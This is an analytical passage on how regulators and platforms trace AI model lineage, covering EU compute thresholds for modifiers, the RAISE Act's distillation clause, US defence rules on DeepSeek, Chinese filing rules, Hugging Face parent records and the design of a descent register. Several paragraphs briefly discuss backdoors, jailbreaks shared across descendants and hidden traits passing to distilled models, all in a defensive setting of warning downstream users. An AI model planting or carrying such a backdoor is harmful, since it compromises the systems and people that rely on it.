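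A search through a model's ancestry ends at a model trained from random weights, usually published by a company, whereas a search for a beneficial owner ends at a person. A supervisor who wants to know who controls the company then has to search through its shareholders. If a model learned from web text, the search through its ancestry may have no clear endpoint, because that text includes the output of older models that nobody deliberately chose as sources.

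In finance, it makes sense to hold the owner responsible because the owner profits and can give orders. The maker of an ancestral model may do neither, yet it may have caused a fault in a later model or be the only party able to explain it. Anyone writing a rule for models has to choose whether responsibility should depend on profit, control, causing the fault or being able to explain it.

### Share of compute

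A share of a model's training compute is the closest equivalent to a shareholding in it, and these shares add up to 100%. Company 1 performed about 71% of the 8.4×10²⁴ training operations that went into model C, and Companies 2 and 3 performed about 14% each.

The EU uses compute to decide when a new party becomes responsible. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

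In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modifier used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". A third of A's compute is 2×10²⁴ operations. Company 2 used 1.2×10²⁴ to make B, which is below the threshold. Company 3 used the same amount to make C, which is also below the threshold, whether the original model is A or B.

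The reason for using a fraction lies in how compute grows. For most large language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If A has 100 billion weights and Company 1 trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 6×10²⁴ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the two companies' compute can be compared by counting tokens. Company 2 would have used about 2 trillion tokens, and it would have needed more than 3.3 trillion to become a provider. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, people who modify large models would reach it with less text than people who modify small ones.

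If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²². A is in the lower group, so if Company 2 had no idea how Company 1 trained A, its 1.2×10²⁴ operations would be 36 times the substitute threshold, and Company 2 would become a provider. The substitute is nearly always lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the original model's actual compute, because models usually enter each group by exceeding its threshold. Much like the Basel rules for funds, this gives a company that can find out about its parent model a reason to do so.

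A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. It must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. Publishing the model under a genuinely open licence removes the documentation duties and the need for a representative. But if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, whatever its licence. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide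 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few companies that modify a model will cross the compute threshold for becoming its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Cursor's own compute for Composer 2 was about nine times the threshold, so Cursor would be the model's provider in the EU if the model counts as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, report that the Commission's preliminary approach treated models that can only write code as too narrow to be general-purpose. They disagree, because code runs in everything from banks to medical devices.

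### Compute that nobody adds up

Companies 2 and 3 together added 40% to A's compute, and how the EU treats that 40% depends on who did the training. Because each company did one round, neither becomes a provider. If Company 1 had done both rounds, the result would still count as the same model, since Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new one. If Company 2 had done both, it is unclear whether it would become a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether one modifier's changes accumulate, and advises companies to keep a running total.

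The problem grows with the length of the chain. Suppose ten companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, and each measures its addition against that model's compute. The last model will have almost 14 times A's compute (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), or about 8×10²⁵ operations, but none of the ten will have crossed the line. The Commission's earlier proposal had a partial remedy. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. The second company in this chain would have met that condition. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such rule.

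Merges raise a different difficulty. The hobbyist who made D did almost no training and so cannot cross a threshold based on new compute. But under the guidelines, a merged model's own cumulative compute includes the training of the weights that went into it. Adding the totals for C and S gives at least 1.44×10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Counting their shared ancestor A only once gives 8.4×10²⁴ plus whatever the maker of S spent on fine-tuning, which is probably below the threshold. Counting A once makes more sense because Company 1 trained it once, but the guidelines' instructions on merging do not mention shared ancestors.

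This kind of accounting does not apply to E. Company 4 is the provider of E because it trained a complete model. The guidelines exclude the compute that went into a parent used for distillation, so nothing Companies 1 to 3 did counts towards E. When assessing whether E reaches the systemic-risk threshold, Company 4 must count the compute it used to generate D's text, unless that text is publicly available.

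A more basic objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning A on 10 million tokens would take about a millionth of the compute used to train A. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in ways its developer did not expect, and give the example of an organisation training a capable model on hate speech. They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of the likely consequences. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major new risk. This would cover small but dangerous changes, but the company would be judging whether its own product triggers duties it would rather avoid, so somebody else would have to check at least some of the reviews. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the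 EU AI Act* adds that downstream companies may find compute hard to measure.

It is also unclear who must keep the documentation for B and C. Orrick infers that Company 1 remains responsible for modified versions that stay below the one-third threshold, although the Act does not oblige Companies 2 and 3 to tell it what they did. Company 1 could require reports in its licence, but an open model might lose its exemptions if the terms are strict. There may be an exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg also argue that branding a model should make a company its provider. If they are right, the threshold protects fewer companies than it seems to, because a company that releases a fine-tune normally puts its name on it.

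The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not alter the compute threshold. An AI Office FAQ described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains how duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the result. This approach gives control more weight than a test based on compute alone. The Commission may still revise the threshold, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities.

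### Any descent of weights

A rule could instead count every descendant, however small the change. Cisco published such a definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, with its software for identifying a model's ancestors. Under this definition, a model descends from an earlier one if its makers started training from the earlier model's trained weights, distilled it from the earlier model, transformed the earlier model mechanically (by quantizing or merging it, for example) or copied the earlier model. Any sequence of these steps also counts, with no minimum share and no limit on the number of steps, so A is an ancestor of B, C, S and D.

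The Constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch, so the two are unrelated. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights are also unrelated under this definition, although the same company made both. Cisco argues that a looser definition would extend licence claims to every model of a similar design and produce false warnings about shared vulnerabilities. For country restrictions, the stricter definition means that a ban on all the descendants of one Llama 2 model would not cover the other, so a government that distrusts a developer has to name the developer as well.

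Distillation fits awkwardly into a definition based on weights. Cisco counts it as indirect descent, but treats training on synthetic data as an unsettled question that a later version may address. E could be either case. If Company 4 set out to make E imitate D, then E descends from D and, through D, from all the others. If Company 4 used D's text as one more source of training material, the Constitution gives no firm answer, even if the text and the resulting weights are the same in both cases.

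Licences for open-weight models also attach terms to descendants, and each licence defines for itself which models count. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built or improved with Llama, or with Llama's outputs, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models count a model as a derivative if its makers trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. Both licences can therefore cover models that inherit no weights from the original. They are contracts, however, and it is doubtful that they bind someone who obtained the outputs from a third party and never accepted the terms.

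Counting every descendant of a model imposes a much smaller burden when the consequence is an entry in a record than when it is a legal duty. A law that required safety tests for every descendant would cover about 624,000 of the Hugging Face models that Wei and colleagues mapped, most of them adapters or quantized copies.

### Learning from outputs

New York's legislature included distilled models in the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most powerful models, which it passed in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. It described distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act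 that December after agreeing to amendments modelled on California's frontier AI law, so the June wording is a useful drafting example but may not match the law now in force.

The clause addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, since a student can acquire much of its teacher's ability for a small part of the cost. But it would not cover a student as large as its teacher, or one trained by reinforcement learning, in which the teacher only grades the student's answers. The teacher also had to qualify through its own training compute, so a student distilled from a distilled model would not have counted. A is too small for the act in any case, but even in a larger version of the example, E would count only if D, a merge that took almost no new training, somehow passed the compute test itself. The duties in the June version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on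 training frontier models, so small companies that distilled one were exempt.

Without limits of this kind, a test based on outputs would cover almost everyone, because text written by models is now spread across the web. For this reason, the European Commission's totals exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which it notes may be indistinguishable from other public data. For clear cases, Hacker and Holweg suggest presuming that a model distilled from one above a legal threshold has the same capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. This would cover students that learn from powerful teachers with little compute, but a regulator would first have to show that distillation took place.

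### Who owns the developer

The American defence budget law for 2026 uses company ties to decide which AI to restrict. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Department of Defense to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and forbids contractors to use it in their work for the department. The term covers AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, by its parent High-Flyer, or by any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20%. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers, for example for research or national security testing.

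Under the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance against companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the ban on contractors takes effect only if the Secretary issues that guidance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe a broader ban on AI from those countries in general.

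The section covers shareholdings in detail but models only briefly. It applies to AI developed by the named companies and to "successor artificial intelligence", a phrase it does not define, which Freshfields warns could raise complex questions. For instance, NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training a DeepSeek model. The most natural reading is that a successor must also come from DeepSeek or a company linked to High-Flyer, which would allow NVIDIA's model. A looser reading counts anything built from a DeepSeek model as a successor, so a contractor using NVIDIA's model would be breaking the rule. A separate section on the intelligence agencies also refers to DeepSeek's "successors", according to the Congressional Research Service.

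Suppose that High-Flyer bought 20% of Company 2. B would become covered AI, although its weights had not changed. Contractors could still use A and, on the natural reading, C, even though C contains everything that Company 2 did to A. If High-Flyer later reduced its stake to 19% and gave no funding or support, contractors could probably use B again, since the section refers to stakes in the present tense. Tying coverage to ownership makes sense if the worry is that an owner can demand users' data or interfere with a service, but much less sense if the worry is something that Company 2 put into the weights.

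### Who puts the model to use

China's rules start with the service that the public sees. They apply to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, including chat rooms, blogs and small apps as well as large platforms. 李 and 徐, two lawyers at the firm Guantao, quote the main articles in their guide *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*. The operator of such a service must carry out a safety assessment, file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch and display its filing number. Companies that supply the technology behind these services must also file.

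李 and 徐 conclude that a company building a public service by directly calling an already filed model needs only to register the service, and that a company using a model purely internally currently needs neither filing nor registration. The developer's filing thus partly covers everyone who uses the unmodified model, and the authorities still learn through registration who is offering it to the public.

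Suppose Company 1 has filed A in China, and a shop opens a public chatbot there. If the chatbot calls A directly, the shop registers. If it runs on C, the shop can hardly rely on the filing for A, because two companies have since retrained the model. The shop would presumably need its own filing or one from Company 3. Company 2 might have no duty, because it offers no service and supplies none directly.

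This kind of rule is relatively easy to enforce, because a service for the public is hard to hide. 李 and 徐 describe how in 2024 the internet regulator in Chongqing ordered a small local studio to shut down a ChatGPT service launched without an assessment. The regulator could act against the studio even though OpenAI was beyond its reach. The weakness is that the operator may know little about the model. The particulars listed in the filing rules include the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, but not the model's parents. However, Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* notes that a related rule requires service providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

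Chinese courts also consider what the operator did to the model. In a case about the cartoon hero Ultraman, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that a platform offering image-generation adapters had contributed to copyright infringement. According to Just Security, the court stressed that the platform had modified an open-source model for particular uses and profited directly from the results, and so owed a higher duty of care. Modification mattered because the platform also profited and had contact with users, and the amount of compute played no part.

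### The tests on one chain

The table assumes that all five models are on sale in the EU, that High-Flyer owns 20% of Company 2, and that a shop in China runs a public chatbot on C.

| Link | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | EU guidelines | Companies 1 and 4 are providers. Companies 2 and 3 and the hobbyist are not. |
| Descent of weights | Model Provenance Constitution | B, C, S and D all descend from A. E does too if Company 4 meant it to imitate D. |
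| Learning from outputs | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, ignoring its size limits | E is linked to D, and Company 4 is responsible. |
| Ownership of the developer | Section 1532 | B is banned from US defence work. C is banned only on a loose reading of "successor". |
| Use in a public service | Chinese filing rules | The shop is responsible, along with whoever supplies it with C. |

The answers differ widely for Company 3. It made the model that the shop's customers talk to, yet it has no provider duties in the EU and, on the natural reading, falls outside section 1532. Under the Constitution, its model, C, is plainly a descendant of A, but this describes only C's history and does not make Company 3 answerable for anything.

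For warnings about a backdoor or a jailbreak, descent of weights is the best of these tests. An unnecessary warning about A wastes the time it takes to test a model, but a missed warning may leave someone using a compromised system. Students trained from different starting weights can have lower priority, since hidden traits passed to them weakly in the experiments on subliminal learning. Requiring a minimum share of compute would be a mistake here, because every copy of A carries the backdoor until someone removes it.

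Safety duties need a narrower link, because they cost money. They can reasonably fall on whoever made a change that could alter the risk, and the combination that Hacker and Holweg propose comes closer to this than compute alone. Compute should also be added up along a chain, as the Commission's earlier proposal would have required when the total passed 10²⁵. But the last company to contribute might then become responsible after adding very little, while earlier companies that contributed more escaped responsibility. Limiting the last company's duties to its own changes, as the EU already does for modifiers, would reduce this problem, but somebody would still have to assess the model as a whole.

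Restrictions on foreign AI need at least two tests. An ownership test suits concerns about data and access when the developer or an affiliate also runs the service. To catch planted behaviour, the authority has to trace the weights through later models, whoever owns the developers of those models. Section 1532 applies an ownership test to both concerns and relies on the word "successor" to cover the weights, which is inadequate because the word is undefined.

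When a service harms a member of the public, the operator is the natural place to start, because the victim can identify the operator and the operator can switch the service off the same day. But the operator often cannot repair the model and may not know who can. Disputes about copied capabilities depend instead on whose outputs a developer used and on what terms it obtained them.

An authority could use one record of descent for all of these purposes, but the record would have to include how each model was made, who made it and how much compute they used. Listing only a single parent model would be enough for almost none of these purposes.

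## Declaring a model's parents, and the design of a register

Hugging Face lets publishers of open-weight models name a model's parents, but does not require it. A model on the site can have a model card, a text file that describes it, with a block of labelled data at the top. The label "base_model" names the parent, or lists several parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, unless the publisher specifies this. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, which documents these labels, lists no relationship for distillation. Publishers do not have to write a model card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

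Most leave the parent out. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on the site named one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) later counted 568,496 out of 1,922,385, or 29.6%. *modelDNA* gives a milder version, that over 60% of models document no parent, and cites Horwitz and colleagues for it. Their 60% is actually the share of models with no model card. The share that names no parent is above 70%. (The network that Wei and colleagues mapped looks much better documented, but it covers less than a third of the site.)

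Some of these models have no parent. An empty field can mean that the publisher started from random weights, forgot to name a parent, did not know it or preferred not to say, and a reader can't tell which. A completed field is not much more reliable, because Hugging Face does not verify it. The site once ran a volunteer drive to fill in missing parents by hand.

### How quickly licence terms disappear from view

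Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how much information these records preserve from one generation of models to the next. They studied licence terms that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. Their data, collected in October 2025, cover 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face.

To reconstruct lineage, their program first took the parents named in the labelled data. It then searched each model card for links, tables and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and searched model names for suffixes that mark quantized copies. It discarded names it could not match to a model on the site, and ignored models that a card mentioned only to compare test scores. This produced 1,033,781 lineage links between models.

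To check the program, the researchers had GPT-5 read the records of 417 models. The program found 93.8% of the parents that GPT-5 found, and 94.2% of the parents it reported matched GPT-5's. But when GPT-5 found no parent, the program still reported one nearly a third of the time. These scores measure how well the program reads model cards, so they wouldn't reveal a card that names the wrong parent.

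A second program classified the licences as restrictive, permissive or unknown. In 189 of 200 test cases, it correctly identified whether the licence restricted harmful uses. Xu and colleagues then traced the recorded descendants of the 1,916 models that had a restrictive licence and no recorded parent, for up to ten steps. They assigned each of the 133,812 descendants to one of four audit states.

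| Audit state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Undecidable, missing | The model's own licence is missing or unrecognised. |
| Undecidable, ambiguous | The model has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing. Or the model merges restrictive and permissive parents, with too little evidence to settle which terms apply. |
| Inconsistent | The model has a permissive licence, although an ancestor's licence requires descendants to keep its restrictions. |
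| Decidable | None of these problems applies. |

The auditable share is the proportion of models in the last two states. An inconsistent model counts as auditable because the evidence is enough to conclude that the publisher dropped terms it should have kept.

Restrictions disappear from view quickly. The share of descendants that still display them, R, falls with the number of steps from the source, h, roughly as

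R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

The half-life is therefore 1.31 steps. The formula gives about 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five.

The auditable share falls less smoothly. It is 0.38 after one step, rises above 0.5 at some of the next three, and then drops to 0.26 at the sixth step and 0.09 at the seventh. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share is 0.20 or lower, which is the seventh. A seven-step horizon makes the records sound more useful than they are, because 62% of models are already undecidable one step from the source. With a cut-off of 0.40, the horizon would be one step.

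The study measures licence evidence along visible lineage only. A fine-tune whose publisher names no parent does not appear as a descendant of any model, and if it has a restrictive licence it may be among the 1,916 starting points. The half-life therefore does not measure how quickly records of parentage disappear, which could be faster or slower. The missing category may also be too large, because the researchers count a licence that fits neither group as unknown, and this could include a readable licence that bans only commercial use. A restriction can also remain legally binding after it disappears from the model card.

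Xu and colleagues checked whether open software has the same problem by examining the main public collection of Python packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived works to keep its terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score was 0.53 after one step, 0.42 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.30 after four. It rose again at the fifth and sixth steps, where few packages remained. The first step therefore lowers the score about as much as it does for models, but the decline then levels off.

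Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to packages naming their dependencies in a machine-readable list. Installing a package usually fetches everything on that list, so a developer who leaves something out soon finds out. A fine-tuned model runs equally well if its card never mentions the parent, unless it is an adapter, which is useless without the parent. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because the Python figures measure how strict the licences are and exclude packages whose licence the researchers could not identify, while the auditable share for models depends mostly on whether there is a licence.

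### Inheriting terms or declaring them

Xu and colleagues also simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in the missing terms. Under one policy, a model without known terms inherits the strictest terms found among its ancestors. A second policy, under which it inherits terms only if all its ancestors with known terms agree, gave almost the same results. Under mandatory declaration, every model must have definite terms. It inherits them where it can, and otherwise the platform treats it as restrictive. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, when the platform applies each policy to a given share of the models with missing terms.

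| Share of gaps enforced | Inherit the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

At 75%, the result depended heavily on which models the simulation happened to pick. Under either policy, the horizon barely moved in some runs and rose past 30 steps in others.

Many models without a licence cannot inherit one because none of their ancestors declared one, and often they have no declared ancestor at all. Enforcing the inheritance rule more strictly does not help these models. They also make the terms of any model built from them unclear. If the hobbyist had merged C with a model of unknown origin and no licence, the terms of the merge would be ambiguous however clear C's were, and so would the terms of everything built on it.

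Another reason partial enforcement does little is that a model's status depends on all its ancestors. If a model and its ancestors have five gaps in total, and the platform fills each with a probability of 50%, it fills all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 75%, it still fills all five only 24% of the time.

Mandatory declaration does better at moderate enforcement because it also settles the terms of models that have nothing to inherit, so they no longer make their descendants' terms unclear. But some of the improvement comes from how the simulation counts settled models. It counts a model once it has definite terms, even if its maker intended different ones. It also assumes the recorded parents are correct.

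A platform applying the same idea to parentage could not fill empty fields with a default, because it cannot guess a model's parents. It could instead require publishers to name the parents or choose "none" or "unknown". A publisher who wanted to hide a parent would then have to make a false statement rather than leave the field blank.

### Registers so far

Hugging Face can set rules only for its own site, and many closed models never appear there. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments keep registers of the most powerful models. They point out that registration is often the first step towards legal action in other industries, because it identifies someone an authority can hold responsible. The registers they found had narrower purposes. New York City listed the algorithms its agencies used, China collected filings on services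 that could sway public opinion, and the EU planned a list of high-risk systems that would mainly be a contact directory.

The proposed register entry includes the developer's identity, the model's size, its training compute, the types of data used, the architecture, security measures and test results. The summary of fields does not include parent models. Yet the compute figure is supposed to cover both initial training and later fine-tuning, so a company that built on another developer's model would have to report that developer's compute with no field for naming the model.

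The EU now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider that has modified an existing general-purpose model must name that model under "model dependencies" and link to that model's summary, if there is one. The duty took effect in August 2025 and covers open models too. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

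The EU has no central register of these summaries. Each provider publishes its own, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from them. In 2026, with enforcement due in August, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published a summary. The lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by the time enforcement began, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to lack one. The prospect of fines probably increased compliance, although the lab may also have become better at finding summaries.

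Many of the summaries are poor. The lab grades them with a method developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). When enforcement began, most summaries earned about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These grades cover the whole summary, so they are only indirect evidence of how well providers report parent models.

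### Who must file, and when

McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid filling the register with thousands of low-risk models. In their example, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens
- the model uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when running
- training took at least 10²³ operations and the model specialises in, or has shown dangerous ability in, a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

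None of the five models in the imaginary chain would qualify unless it met the last condition. C's whole ancestry adds up to only 8.4×10²⁴ operations.

Such a threshold is reasonable for a register of dangerous models, but it does not work for tracing descent, because a small model can be the only connection between two large ones. The EU already has this problem. Company 4 is the provider of E, so it must publish a summary that names D as the source of its training text. That summary should link to D's, but D has none, because the hobbyist is not a provider. A reader can therefore trace E back to D, but not to C, S or A.

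A register of descent would therefore need two kinds of entry. Anyone who releases a derived model would file a short entry naming the publisher, the parent models and the operation used to derive the new model from them. Only developers above a threshold would add the longer entry that McKernon and colleagues describe.

They recommend registration before a model's public release. Earlier registration would give authorities more time, but developers would not yet have reliable figures and would have to register many experiments that never reach the public. Public release is slightly too late for tracing descent, because Company 2 could give B to Company 3 privately and never publish it, leaving C with an unregistered parent. Registering a model when it first passes to another organisation would close this gap and still exempt internal experiments.

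Short entries would take publishers little time. Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were adding more than 100,000 models to Hugging Face each month. At five minutes per entry, the publishers of 100,000 models would spend about 8,300 hours a month, equivalent to roughly 50 full-time employees worldwide. Software could fill in much of each entry, since many tools that upload models to Hugging Face already add some of the labelled data automatically.

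Grouping versions would save more work. McKernon and colleagues let a developer register several versions as one family and file in full only when a new version exceeds the family's most capable member by, for example, 20% in size, compute or data. If short entries could be grouped too, someone who publishes C at six quantization levels could file once and list all six files. The 20% rule would be unsafe for tracing faults, because a very small amount of fine-tuning can plant a backdoor.

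For open development, the legal effect of filing an entry matters more than the number of fields in it. A hobbyist who needed a registered company or official approval before publishing a merge would probably stop publishing, or move to a site that ignores the register. McKernon and colleagues keep their register separate from any licensing scheme, so developers would report a model without needing permission to release it. But they also require a legally recognised entity behind each model, which suits frontier developers but not hobbyists. The short entry could instead accept an account on a model hub, which would hold the developer's contact details.

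McKernon and colleagues also propose requiring businesses to check that the models they use are registered, just as banks must check their customers. If registration depended on a compute threshold, a buyer of C would need to know how much compute went into A to tell whether C needed an entry. If every released descendant needs at least a short entry, the buyer only has to check that C has one.

### Entering merges and distillation

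Inherited weights and learned outputs need separate fields, because they carry different risks. The short entries for D and E might read as follows.

| Field | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | the hobbyist | Company 4 |
| Starting weights | C and S | none, started from random weights |
| Operation | merge in equal shares | full training |
| Teacher models | none | D |
| New compute | almost none | a full training run |

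Hugging Face's form can record that D came from C and S, but it has no field for their shares. The hobbyist could supply these with almost no effort, because the popular merging tool mergekit works from a configuration file that lists the models and their shares, and some people already publish theirs. Company 4 could enter E in the form only by misdescribing it as a fine-tune of D.

An entry needs to name only the model's direct parents, because their entries name their parents in turn. If each model has a permanent identifier, a program can follow both of D's lines of descent, detect that they meet at A, and count A's compute once.

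Merges also need a link to each parent's licence. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merges with at least one restrictive parent. When the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of the merges had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restrictive. The gap persisted among similar merges, although differences in model age may explain part of it.

For distillation, the EU template is the best existing precedent. A provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic text to train the provider's own model or graded that model's answers. The provider must also give some information about teacher models that are not on the market, including its own unreleased ones. It need not mention models that only cleaned or enriched the data.

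The template doesn't make a provider name the teacher when the synthetic text comes from a public dataset that somebody else compiled. The provider lists only the dataset, and a general description is enough if the dataset makes up no more than 3% of the public data of its type. Company 4 could therefore train on a published collection of D's text without naming D. OLMo 3 acquired its Llama-written prompts through published datasets in much the same way. Giving datasets their own entries that name their teachers would solve this, but it would require a large change in habits. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name any training dataset.

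A declaration form cannot force a developer to name a teacher model that it had no right to use. If a rival's terms forbid training on its outputs, a developer that truthfully names the rival's model admits to breaking those terms. Declarations of distillation will therefore be least complete in the cases that cause the most disputes.

### Who may see the record

Developers can reasonably object that a detailed record would help their competitors. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the register confidential but publish a searchable list of registered models for buyers to check. The European Commission's template makes more public, including the names of parent and teacher models, but does not require the exact mix of training data.

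More sensitive information goes into the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice. Each item on the form is marked for one or more of the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, and companies that build on the model. All three may see the model's parents, and a provider whose model has none must write "N/A". The regulators get the information only on request and must keep it confidential, under rules that the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces.

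The form is less useful for compute. The AI Office can obtain the precise figure and national authorities the order of magnitude, but the form does not give the figure to companies that build on the model, such as Company 2, which needs A's compute to apply the one-third test. The code lets such companies request further information they need to comply with the law, and a signatory should normally answer within 14 days. But if A is open-weight and exempt from these documentation duties, Company 2 has no such right.

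The names of parent models should be public in most cases. A company may have commercial reasons to hide whose model it started from, as Cursor did with Kimi, but its customers need the name to know which security warnings apply to them, and the name reveals much less than the training recipe does. A stronger objection is that a public record of which models descend from which would help attackers find every model likely to share a known jailbreak. But attackers can already do this for models whose cards name a parent, and defenders cannot find the remaining models without such a record. Hobbyists' legal names can stay private, since anyone tracing a fault needs only a way to contact them.

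### Sending corrections downstream

Suppose Company 1 discovers a backdoor in A. On Hugging Face, it can publish a repaired version and use the "new_version" field to link to it from A's page. This helps people who visit the page, but it doesn't repair B, and Company 2 may have downloaded A a year earlier and have no reason to return.

A register could send the warning itself. It would search for entries that name A as a parent, finding B and S, then for entries that name either of those, and so on until it reached C and D. It would contact each model's publisher. Company 4 should also hear about the problem, with lower priority. Each publisher could then record whether it had tested, repaired or withdrawn its model, and buyers could see which warnings remained unanswered.

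Errors in the record need a similar arrangement. If Company 1 admits that A started from somebody else's weights, the ancestry of every model derived from A changes. If a central register stores only each model's direct parents, correcting A's entry is enough. The EU's summaries are on separate websites, so correcting one does not update the others, although a patient reader can follow the links between them.

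A register should also keep a model's entry for at least as long as any descendant remains in use. Xu and colleagues discarded references to parents that they could not match to a model on Hugging Face, and a model's descendants can be left with such references when its page disappears. Signatories to the EU's code must keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release.

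McKernon and colleagues suggest that publishers review their entries twice a year. The EU requires providers to update the summary every six months if they have trained the model on new data, or sooner if the change is significant. A hobbyist's merge never changes after release, so its entry needs updating only when somebody finds a mistake.

### Signatures, bills of materials and attestations

Cryptography can make some of these declarations harder to forge. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. To sign model C, Company 3 computes the model's hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

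A signature stops an impostor from altering C and passing it off as Company 3's work, but it gives no information about A. Although C's weights are nearly the same as A's, the two hashes are as different as those of unrelated files. Company 3 could delete every mention of A and still produce a valid signature, because the signature proves who released the file but not which model it descends from. The EU's documentation form includes evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, but marks it for regulators only, even though companies that download the model have at least as much use for it.

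A bill of materials is a list of a product's components in a format that software can read. For a model, it can include the parents, datasets, training software and licences. If it gives each parent's hash as well as its name, a buyer can confirm which version of B went into C and then look up B's own list. After a warning about A, the buyer can search all its products for A's descendants within minutes. But the list is still a declaration. A signature shows who made it, which helps if it later turns out to be false, but doesn't reveal parents that were left out.

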